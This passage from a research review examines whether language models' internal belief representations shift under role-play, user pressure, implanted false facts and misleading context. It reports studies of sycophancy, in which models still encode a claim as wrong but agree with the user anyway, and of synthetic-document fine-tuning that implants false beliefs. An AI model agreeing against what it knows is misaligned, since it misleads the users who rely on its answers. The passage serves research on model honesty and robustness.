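The clearest case of a reading that reverses comes from Google DeepMind. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly studied Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with each of the two possible answers and read its activations as it processed the word "Yes" or "No". Their main measure is a gap, so a uniform shift cancels out:

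margin = Σ [φ(question, factual answer) − φ(question, non-factual answer)]

where φ is the probe's score. A negative margin means that the probe now rates the non-factual answers higher.

In Lampinen and colleagues' first test, a user tells the model that today is "opposite day", and two examples follow in which the model gives the opposite of the right answer. The readings of a probe trained on plain questions reversed, and the model's accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 12%. Since the game doesn't change any facts, the probe was probably detecting which answer was appropriate rather than which was true. The researchers therefore trained a second probe on both plain and opposite-day questions, so that it had to rely on a signal that tracked the facts even when the model's answers were reversed.

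They then replayed two existing conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, it praises the power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The table shows how often Gemma answered correctly.

| Questions about | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
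| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The probe's margin stayed positive for general questions but turned negative for questions on the topic of the conversation. The model's answers also changed only on those topic questions, so a broken probe is an unlikely explanation. The general questions are a slightly generous control, because Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly by how well it preserved general facts after these same conversations, but the result held across most of the later layers.

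In a further test, the model played both sides of an argument about its consciousness, and the reading swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Two science-fiction stories, one about a civilisation inside the sun and one about a conscious language model, moved the reading far less than the conversations had. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the changes come from the role the model is playing rather than from a more fundamental change in its knowledge. The stories' weak effect is consistent with the lower retraction rates that Dies and colleagues found after fictional lists.

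In the working sense of "belief" used here, the probe's reading did change, which is evidence that an encoding can change with the answer. But opposite day is only one way to separate facts from appropriate answers. The probe could still be detecting what the current speaker would call correct, and training it on many different roles would be a stricter test. The number of conversations was also small. The chakras result is easier to interpret, because it is debatable whether a chatbot's denial of consciousness is the "factual" answer.

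The readings shifted somewhat less in the smaller 12-billion-parameter Gemma and hardly at all in the 4-billion one, which may simply be worse at using context. Steering was also unreliable. An intervention that pushed Gemma 3 27B towards "yes" on chakra questions with no prior conversation pushed it towards "no" after the conversation about chakras. Researchers who steer a model to test its beliefs therefore need to recheck the intervention's effect in each new context.

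Studies of role-play need a baseline. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) proposes the model's default belief, the position it consistently takes as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. The study samples five answers to each question and discards questions on which the assistant's answer disagrees with the facts. It then tests whether probes still recover the default belief when the model plays a character who contradicts it. If a probe's reading changes under role-play, that could count as a failure of the probe if the researcher wants to track the assistant's position, or as a change in the encoding if the researcher wants to track the character's.

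### Agreement with a user

When a model gives up a correct answer under pressure from a user, it may have stopped encoding the answer as correct, or it may still encode it as correct but agree with the user anyway.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models still encode that a statement is wrong when they agree with it. The study examined attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, in twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, a small set of heads carried a signal that a statement was wrong, both when the model judged the statement alone and when a user pressed the model to agree. Removing these heads' output in Gemma 2 2B raised the rate of agreement with false claims from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy barely changed (69% and 70%).

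The signal therefore affects the model's answers, since the model agrees far more often without it. The claim in the title requires the signal to be present in the 28% of cases in which Gemma agreed with the heads intact, and not only on average across prompts with pressure. A comparison of two Llama versions gives separate support. Sycophancy fell tenfold between Llama 3.1 and 3.3, but the same heads still carried the signal, so the newer training seems to have changed how the model uses the signal without removing it. These results are the best evidence here of models giving answers that differ from what they encode.

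A correct answer in a new session is weaker evidence. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) showed two models false claims alongside their corrections and asked which were true. The models chose the correction more than 98% of the time, and more than 95% of the time even for claims they had accepted in the first turn of a conversation. This rules out ignorance as the reason they accepted the false claims, but it can't show what they encoded during the conversation, because they were asked without that conversation in context.

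*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examined reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. It measured the probabilities of the letters A to D directly after the reasoning, before the model gave its final letter. In one category of failure, the correct letter was still the most probable in 84% of cases, which places the error between the reasoning and the answer. But the paper acknowledges that this measure is itself an output, so the result shows a mismatch between two outputs, not between an output and an internal encoding.

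*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports evidence that a model's internal state does change with its answer. The paper used probes trained on Gemma 2 9B's activations to identify the correct letter in multiple-choice questions, then added a wrong hint attributed to a board-certified physician. On questions where the hint changed the model's answer, the probes' accuracy fell below chance, and their predictions matched the letter in the hint. Hints attributed to less authoritative sources had weaker effects. The paper concludes that the hint erases the correct answer from the model's activations.

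This result could occur even if the hint didn't erase the model's encoding of the correct answer. Without a hint, the model usually chooses the correct letter, so the probes may have learned to detect the upcoming choice. A probe that detected only the choice would be wrong on every question where the hint changed the answer, even if the model still encoded the relevant medical knowledge. Training the probes on questions the model gets wrong without a hint would help, because the correct and chosen letters differ on those questions. The current study can't distinguish a shift in the model's encoding from a probe that detects only the model's choice.

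*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) used activations at the end of each sentence in a model's reasoning to predict the log of P(correct answer) / P(the user's wrong answer). The predictions explained 74% of the variance in an 8-billion-parameter model and 48% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The lean towards the user's answer therefore builds up gradually and can be detected before the final answer. But this result has a similar limit, because the quantity predicted is the model's own preference between two answers, which its activations must encode for it to answer at all.

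### Implanted facts

Researchers can also try to make a model believe something false and then check how deep the change goes. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) did this with 24 false facts, such as that cakes normally bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. It compared three methods, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B. The first put the fact in the prompt, using the most effective of 20 persuasive texts. The second edited the weights thought to store the fact. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), trained the model on ordinary web text mixed with 40,000 generated documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true.

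Prompting and SDF both changed behaviour widely. For example, a model given the false cake fact would use 450 °F when it wrote oven software. Editing the weights mostly failed. Slocum and colleagues also challenged the models by telling them to answer from common sense and first principles, or by having Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the false fact for four turns. SDF models usually kept the false fact unless it was absurd, while prompted models often abandoned it.

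A standard truth probe did not show this difference. Slocum and colleagues trained it on 200 true and false statements and counted a fact as implanted only if the probe rated the false version true and the real version false. This criterion is strict because a uniform shift would move both ratings in the same direction. Both prompting and SDF met the criterion for most facts outside the most absurd category.

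For prompted facts, the answer and the probe reading both changed, but the new answer did not hold when the model was challenged. Slocum and colleagues infer that the model never really adopted the fact. The prompt certainly left the weights unchanged, but the challenge also changed the context and could have moved the encoding back. A probe reading taken after the challenge would show whether it did. The probe may also have rated the false version true because that version agreed with the preceding text. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* warns that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

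In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any direction that separates implanted facts from real ones. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 that they had not implanted. They then trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. The probe identified most of the false facts, but among the most plausible ones implanted by SDF, it missed all the invented events from after the model's training data ended and three of the five from before. Identifying a fact as false does not prove that the model treats it as false. The researchers found that one such probe responded partly to how ordinary a statement sounded, and the generated documents used more words of surprise than normal web text does.

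Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found a different result for prompted facts. They used a Jacobian lens, which needs no true-or-false labels and translates a middle-layer activation into the words it makes more likely in the output. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up while Qwen3-8B processed text that treated a prompted falsehood as true. In the original model, these words came up far more than when the prompt contained no fact, so the model seems to have represented the claim as false.

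The original model's answers fit that reading, since reporting what a prompt contains does not require believing it. When the prompt contained a false fact, the model went along with it in 30% of responses to one set of questions, but it did so without naming the prompt as the source in only 8%.

Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model on documents about roughly a thousand false facts, each beginning with a tag that stated the fact, so that it would accept any fact in the tag, including facts it had not seen in training. For these new facts, the words for falsity came up about as rarely as they did for true facts. The encoding did change here, but training had altered the weights so that prompts would have this effect. The belief was still shallower than one implanted by SDF, and gave way more often when a user pushed back.

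The two studies of prompted facts disagree about models that were not trained on those facts. A truth probe on Llama 3.3 70B rated prompted falsehoods as true, while the lens showed Qwen3-8B treating them as false. The models differ in size, and Slocum and colleagues used the most persuasive of 20 prompts, whereas Sutradhar and Roger supplied a bare statement in a tag. Another difference is that Sutradhar and Roger measured the original Qwen model's activations on sentences written by the trained model, because the original seldom asserted the false facts as its own knowledge. The original might well register those sentences as wrong. However, they found a similar result when they measured activations on the prompt alone, so the trained model's sentences are probably not the whole explanation.

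## Can fragile beliefs be identified in advance?

All the tests so far find a fragile belief by putting it under pressure and seeing whether the answer or the activations change. People who rely on a model would rather know beforehand which answers are likely to change. The probability a model assigns to a statement is not enough to tell them, because even a very high probability can be easy to overturn. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets, the probability that ticket 1 loses is 0.99. If we learn that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2, that probability falls to 0.50.

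### Strong beliefs and stable beliefs

On the Lockean thesis, which the philosopher Richard Foley named after John Locke, a person believes a proposition when its probability is high enough. *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability* writes the step from probability to belief as

Bel(X) if P(X) ≥ r > 1/2

where r is the threshold. The lottery causes trouble for this view. With a threshold of 0.95, a person should believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also believe that one ticket will win. Those beliefs can't all be true.

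Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory asks for more than a high probability. In the same work, a proposition X counts as stable if

P(X | Y) > r for every Y that is compatible with X and has P(Y) > 0

X has to stay above the threshold under any supposition that doesn't rule it out. "Ticket 1 will lose" fails this test if we suppose that ticket 1 or ticket 2 wins. Another version of the theory, the Humean thesis, considers only suppositions the person does not disbelieve.

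Two equally probable beliefs can differ on this test. Suppose someone is 80% sure that Riga is in Latvia and 80% sure that Bissau is in Guinea-Bissau, but the belief about Bissau comes from an atlas that has an even chance of being out of date.

| Belief | If the atlas is current | If the atlas is out of date | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riga is in Latvia | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Bissau is in Guinea-Bissau | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

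With a threshold of 0.65, the1 claims about Bissau and Riga both count as beliefs on the Lockean view. The belief about Bissau is unstable because its probability drops to 0.60 if the atlas is out of date. The belief about Riga stays above the threshold even under the hardest supposition that can be built from these possibilities, "Riga is not in Latvia or the atlas is out of date". That supposition has a probability of 0.60, and the cases in which it holds and Riga is in Latvia have a probability of 0.40, so the belief's probability under the supposition is 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67.

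But Leitgeb's condition is very demanding. If the person also tosses a coin, the belief must withstand a new supposition, "Riga is not in Latvia, or the atlas is out of date and the coin landed heads". Under this supposition, the probability that Riga is in Latvia is only 0.50, so an irrelevant coin toss has made the belief unstable. *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* argues that the theory may be too sceptical for real life, and the coin example shows one way it could be.

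### A graded version for language models

Graded belief stability, which Dies and colleagues introduced in September 2026, replaces the all-or-nothing condition with the share of a model's other non-rejected statements that leave a belief above the threshold when supposed true. A single exception therefore lowers the score only slightly.

The motivating example is a model that gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also rates "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. The belief that Oslo is in Norway is then more fragile, although it looks just as strong by itself. A person whose beliefs met Leitgeb's standard would have to reject "Oslo is in Sweden" if they believed that Oslo is in Norway, but language models may not be this consistent.

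The procedure starts with a sAwMIL probe, which assigns each test statement probabilities for "true", "false" and "neither". The belief set B contains the statements for which "true" is the most probable class. The larger set of non-disbeliefs, X, also includes those classed as "neither", on which the model suspends judgment. A false statement can count as a belief, because membership depends only on the probe. The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among the beliefs. For city statements in Llama 3.1 8B, there are 629 beliefs and 1,213 non-disbeliefs, and t is 0.543.

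A second probe then reads sentences of the form "Given x, P", such as "Given the city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates, the city of Surat is located in India". Dies and colleagues trained it on 6,750 such sentences for each model and domain, labelled by a rule from the logic of conditionals. If x is true or neither, the whole sentence takes the label of P. If x is false, the sentence is neither. The probability of "true" that this probe returns serves as the estimate of Pr(P | x), and the stability of P is

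γ(P) = (number of x in X, other than P, with Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of x in X, other than P)

Here is a made-up case with P = "Surat is in India", four conditioning statements and a threshold of 0.50.

| Conditioning statement x | Pr(P given x) | Above 0.50? |
|---|---|---|
| Mâcon is in France | 0.93 | yes |
| Riga is in Latvia | 0.88 | yes |
| Staakess is in Marbate | 0.61 | yes |
| Norminsk is in Jamoates | 0.42 | no |

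The belief survives three of the four statements, so γ is 0.75. The real calculation for cities in Llama 3.1 8B needed 762,348 pairs.

### Results for 12 models

Dies and colleagues applied the measure to 12 chat-tuned open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, released between February 2024 and March 2025. Each figure in the table is a median over the models, except in the third row, where it is a median over pairs of models.

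| | Cities | Medicine | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average stability of a model's beliefs | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Held-out R² from belief probability alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Correlation between models in unexplained stability | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Distance from coherence | 0.015 | 0.052 | 0.062 |

Cities had the highest median stability in 11 of the 12 models. Neither the number of parameters nor the number of layers was consistently related to stability. On beliefs shared by a base model and its chat-tuned version, the chat-tuned version had higher stability in 28 of 36 comparisons.

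The second row shows how far a belief's stability simply reflects its strength. For each model and domain, Dies and colleagues fitted a smooth curve that predicts a belief's stability from its probability, then tested the curve on beliefs left out of the fitting. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the curve does no better than guessing the average. Probability alone accounts for less than half of the variation in stability.

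Some of the rest could be measurement noise, but the third row shows that not all of it is. Beliefs that were more fragile than their probability suggested in one model tended to be so in others, and 99% of the correlations between pairs of models were positive. The correlations are modest, and as Dies and colleagues acknowledge, they may come from features of the sentences or of the probing method that all the models share. For example, an extra clause might make a statement with an unusual name harder for any probe to read.

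The last row concerns coherence, which here means that the readings for P, x and "Given x, P" could all come from a single set of probabilities. Writing T, F and N for the probabilities of true, false and neither, this requires

T(given x, P) ≤ T(P)
F(given x, P) ≤ F(P)
N(given x, P) ≥ F(x)
N(given x, P) ≤ N(P) + F(x)

Suppose the probabilities of true, false and neither are 0.95, 0.02 and 0.03 for P; 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 for x; and 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20 for the conditional sentence. The first and third conditions hold. The second fails because 0.10 exceeds 0.02, and the fourth fails because 0.20 exceeds 0.08.

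The measured probabilities usually break the same two conditions. In no combination of model and domain did more than 0.21% of pairs satisfy all four. Dies and colleagues therefore also calculated how far the nine probabilities would have to move to become coherent:

d = √[(1/9) · Σ (measured − nearest coherent value)²]

They describe the resulting distances as modest, but d averages over nine numbers, most of which may need little change. Moving two probabilities by 0.11 in opposite directions and leaving the other seven unchanged gives a distance of 0.052, the median for medicine. That is enough to move many conditional sentences across the threshold, and Dies and colleagues warn that a small distance does not guarantee an unchanged stability score. The test also checks each pair separately, so passing it would not show that a model's beliefs are consistent as a whole.

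### Do less stable beliefs move more when challenged?

A measure of fragility should predict how beliefs respond to kinds of pressure that were not used to build it. Dies and colleagues tested this with pairs of beliefs that had nearly the same probability but different stability. Each of the 36 combinations of model and domain had between 276 and 356 pairs, and the average difference in probability within a pair was at most 0.006.

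They asked the model whether each statement was true or false, then challenged the answer three times by doubting it or asking for another check. Both statements in a pair met the same challenges in the same order. If u₀ is the probability the model first gives to its chosen answer, and u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the probabilities of that same answer after each challenge, then movement is

M = (|u₁ − u₀| + |u₂ − u₁| + |u₃ − u₂|) / 3

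Movement measures the average change in a probability from one step to the next, not the number of answers lost. A probability that goes from 0.95 to 0.80, 0.90 and 0.85 has a movement of 0.10, as does one that goes from 0.95 to 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. The first has partly recovered from its initial drop, while the second has fallen at every step and is much closer to a change of answer.

| | Cities | Medicine | Words |
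|---|---|---|---|
| Models in which less stable beliefs moved more on average | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| 95% confidence interval wholly positive | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 95% confidence interval wholly negative | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Median difference in movement | 0.011 | 0.026 | 0.022 |

The less stable beliefs moved more in 30 of the 36 settings, and in 11 of these the interval was entirely above zero. If stability were unrelated to movement, about one of the 36 intervals would be entirely above zero by chance, so 11 is good evidence of a real association in some models. All 11 come from Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. None comes from a Llama model or from either of the two models with more than 70 billion parameters, and the only interval entirely below zero was for Llama 3.2 3B on cities. The association was also weaker in base models, perhaps because they are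 not trained to hold conversations.

Even the largest effect would be a poor guide to a single answer. In Qwen2.5 7B on medicine, the less stable belief in each pair moved 0.10 more on average than the more stable one. The standard error implies that this difference had a standard deviation of about 0.28 across pairs, so the more stable belief must often have moved further.

The matching also doesn't rule out a simpler predictor, the model's initial confidence. The two beliefs in a pair have similar probabilities according to the probe, but the model's own answers may start with different probabilities (u₀). If less stable beliefs tend to have a lower u₀, an ordinary confidence score might identify the fragile answers just as well with much less computation. Matching the pairs on u₀ too would show whether stability improves the prediction.

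### What the stability score depends on

The weakest belief alone sets the threshold t, so one borderline statement can change the score of every other belief. In the Surat example, lowering t from 0.50 to 0.40 raises γ from 0.75 to 1, and raising it to 0.65 lowers γ to 0.50. In medicine, t ranges from 0.357 in Mistral 7B to 0.505 in Gemma 2 9B, which makes average scores hard to compare between models. Testing more statements can lower t but never raise it. Setting t at a low percentile of the beliefs' probabilities would make it less sensitive to a single statement.

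At a threshold such as 0.357, a conditional sentence can also count as preserving the belief when the probe assigns a higher probability to "neither" than to "true".

The stability average weights every conditioning statement equally, whether or not it is relevant to P. Almost none are, since the location of Riga has no bearing on Surat. For an ideal reasoner, an irrelevant x leaves the probability of P unchanged, so nearly every belief would have a stability close to 1. An average of 0.71 or 0.88 must therefore largely reflect how much an irrelevant clause changes the probe's reading. That sensitivity could still predict fragility, because a list of invented cities is also irrelevant text. But it is quite different from the Oslo example, in which a rival claim about the same city makes the belief fragile.

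The mix of conditioning statements also differs by domain. In Llama 3.1 8B, statements on which the model suspends judgment make up about 48% of the non-disbeliefs for cities, 33% for medicine and 60% for words. These statements are presumably mostly about invented things. If they disturb the probe more or less than statements about real things do, the domain averages would differ for that reason alone. Dies and colleagues accept that their domain differences partly reflect the make-up of these sets. The averages also do not match the P-StaT prompt results. Cities score well above words on stability, but the median model withdrew about half of its beliefs in both domains after a synthetic list.

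**Joint or conditional probability.** The first coherence condition, T(given x, P) ≤ T(P), means that no x can make P more probable. Ordinary conditional probability has no such limit. For example, learning that it is raining raises the probability that the street is wet.

The cap comes from the training labels. The sentence "Given x, P" is labelled true only when x is not false and P is true, so a well-calibrated probe estimates the joint probability of these two conditions. Dividing that by the probability that x is not false gives the conditional probability. Suppose P is true with probability 0.90 and false otherwise, and an unrelated x is false with probability 0.40. The joint probability is 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54, while the conditional probability is still 0.90. With a threshold of 0.55, the joint probability makes P look unstable under x only because x is doubtful.

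The effect is small for most statements in X, which are unlikely to be false, but severe for the weakest belief. The probability of that belief equals t, so coherent readings could never rise above t, and its stability would be zero whatever the model's other beliefs were. Part of the link between strength and stability therefore follows from arithmetic. The actual readings mostly stay within the cap, since the conditional sentence gets no more support than P alone in 87–98% of pairs, depending on the setting.

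Dies and colleagues say plainly that their estimate is not a normalised conditional probability. They left it that way so that a shift from "true" to "neither" would count against a belief. They also tried an alternative that does the division. It probes sentences of the form "x and P" for all nine combinations of true, false and neither, and computes

Pr(P | x) = Pr(x not false, P true) / [Pr(x not false, P true) + Pr(x not false, P false)]

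With this estimator, nearly all beliefs in all three domains have a stability close to 1, and most of the gap between cities and the other domains disappears. The ranking of beliefs by stability changes much less, with median correlations of 0.71 to 0.81 between the two methods. Less stable beliefs still moved more under challenge in 26 of the 36 settings. But this estimator is also flawed, because writing "P and x" instead of "x and P" changes its results.

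### Asking related questions instead

A model's answers to neighbouring questions might reveal which beliefs are fragile, without access to its activations. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, started with 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they told the model that several other AI agents had agreed on a wrong answer, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. The model had been equally consistent on all 995 questions, so repeating them did not show which answers it would keep.

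One proposed explanation for fragile beliefs is that some correct answers are isolated, meaning that the model gets related questions wrong. One model always named Queen Emma as the co-founder of the Queen's Medical Center in Hawaii, but answered "no" when asked whether Emma is remembered as the founder of a hospital there. After reading an unrelated remark about Queen Victoria, it named Victoria as the co-founder. The example is a little unfair because the related question used only the name "Emma", and the model may not have known which Emma it meant.

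Neighbor-Consistency Belief, or NCB, turns the idea into a score. For a fact with m neighbouring questions, it is

NCB = p · (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ)^(1/m)

where p is the share of attempts in which the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the same shares for the neighbours. Xu and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each main question and 10 to each neighbour. If a model always gets the main question right and gets four neighbours right in 100%, 90%, 80% and 10% of attempts, its NCB is 0.52, although the ordinary average for the neighbours is 0.70. A single neighbour that the model never answers correctly brings the score to zero, so one badly worded question can do a lot of damage.

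The dataset has 2,000 facts that do not change over time, each with about eight related questions, called neighbours. Some neighbours ask about an attribute of the correct answer, some ask about a consequence of it, and some ask the model to pick it out from similar candidates. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the questions, and each one had to pass automated checks and get approval from at least two of three human experts.

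Xu and colleagues justify the score by comparing two kinds of model: one with connected knowledge, which gets nearly all the neighbouring facts right, and one that has memorised only the main fact and guesses the rest. With eight yes-or-no questions, a guesser would get them all right about once in 256 tries, so a perfect record strongly favours the first kind. But the comparison leaves out a model that has memorised all nine facts separately, which would get the same score without any connections between them.

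In one type of stress test, other agents gave a wrong answer to the question or discussed true facts about a similar entity, such as Leibniz when the right answer was Newton. In the other, misleading text was attributed to sources ranging from an anonymous forum post to a biography in *Nature*. Xu and colleagues used only questions that a model had answered correctly every time, and compared the 35% that had the highest NCB to the 35% that had the lowest. The table shows what percentage of its accuracy the model lost when it answered directly.

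| Model | Peers, low NCB | Peers, high NCB | Sources, low NCB | Sources, high NCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.7 | 16.0 | 20.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.8 | 17.6 | 24.3 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 22.6 | 11.3 | 22.1 | 12.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 28.3 | 18.7 | 19.3 | 11.8 |

In every row, the low-NCB answers lost roughly one and a half to two times as much accuracy as the high-NCB ones. The true gap for the reasoning model may be wider, because the accuracy figures exclude refusals and that model refused low-NCB questions more often. The difference persisted in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size. Asking a model to reconsider its answer in a second turn usually reduced the accuracy loss, while asking it to reason first sometimes increased the loss.

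These differences are much clearer than those for graded belief stability, but they could instead reflect how familiar the models were with the facts. When DeepSeek-V3 rated the facts for popularity on a scale of 1 to 10, the median was about 7 for the high-NCB group and 4 for the low one. The low-NCB facts were also more difficult. Models probably met the popular facts more often in training, which would help them both answer the neighbours and resist a false answer. Xu and colleagues also found that a fifth of the neighbours, about two questions per fact, separated the groups nearly as well as the full set. Two questions could easily be enough to show whether a model knows a topic well, but they can't show much about how its knowledge is connected. Comparing facts of equal popularity would help distinguish these explanations.

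Someone who only wants a warning that a belief is fragile may not need to know the reason. NCB requires about 110 short answers per fact and works on models whose activations are private. But it needs the correct answers to the main question and its neighbours, so it can't score a false belief that the model holds firmly. Graded belief stability can, because its belief set includes any false statement that the probe classifies as true.

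### Training models to resist misleading context

Xu and colleagues also tried to make newly learned facts less fragile. They took 100 facts that Qwen2.5 32B got wrong and taught them to the model in three ways. The first used paraphrased questions and answers, and the second used questions and answers based on supporting evidence. The third, structure-aware training, started from the model trained on paraphrases and made two copies of it. One copy, the teacher, stayed fixed and saw only the question x. The other, the student, saw the same question after a passage c, which contained either related facts or ordinary web text. Training adjusted the student to minimise

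D = Σ P_teacher(y | x) · ln [P_teacher(y | x) / P_student(y | c, x)]

summed over the possible outputs y. D is zero when the passage makes no difference to the student's output. If the teacher gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the passage pulls the student to 0.5 and 0.5, D is 0.37.

| Accuracy (%) | Before training | Paraphrases | Supporting evidence | Structure-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
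| No pressure | 4.8 | 92.4 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| Misleading peers | 8.2 | 20.1 | 31.0 | 58.1 |
| Misleading sources | 4.6 | 41.6 | 35.7 | 63.0 |

The gain under pressure is large, and scores on general knowledge and mathematics benchmarks stayed close to those of the other two methods. Some of the gain may come from extra training, because the structure-aware model saw about twice as many examples. The method trains the model to give the same answer whatever text comes first and doesn't directly train it to answer neighbouring questions correctly, so its success is weak evidence that connected knowledge protects a belief. Training with only the web passages would show whether the related facts contribute anything.

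A model trained to disregard the preceding text could also disregard a valid correction. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method could make false information harder to correct with evidence, but their stress tests include only misleading pressure. Testing the model on passages that correct a false trained fact would show how far its new resistance extends to valid corrections.
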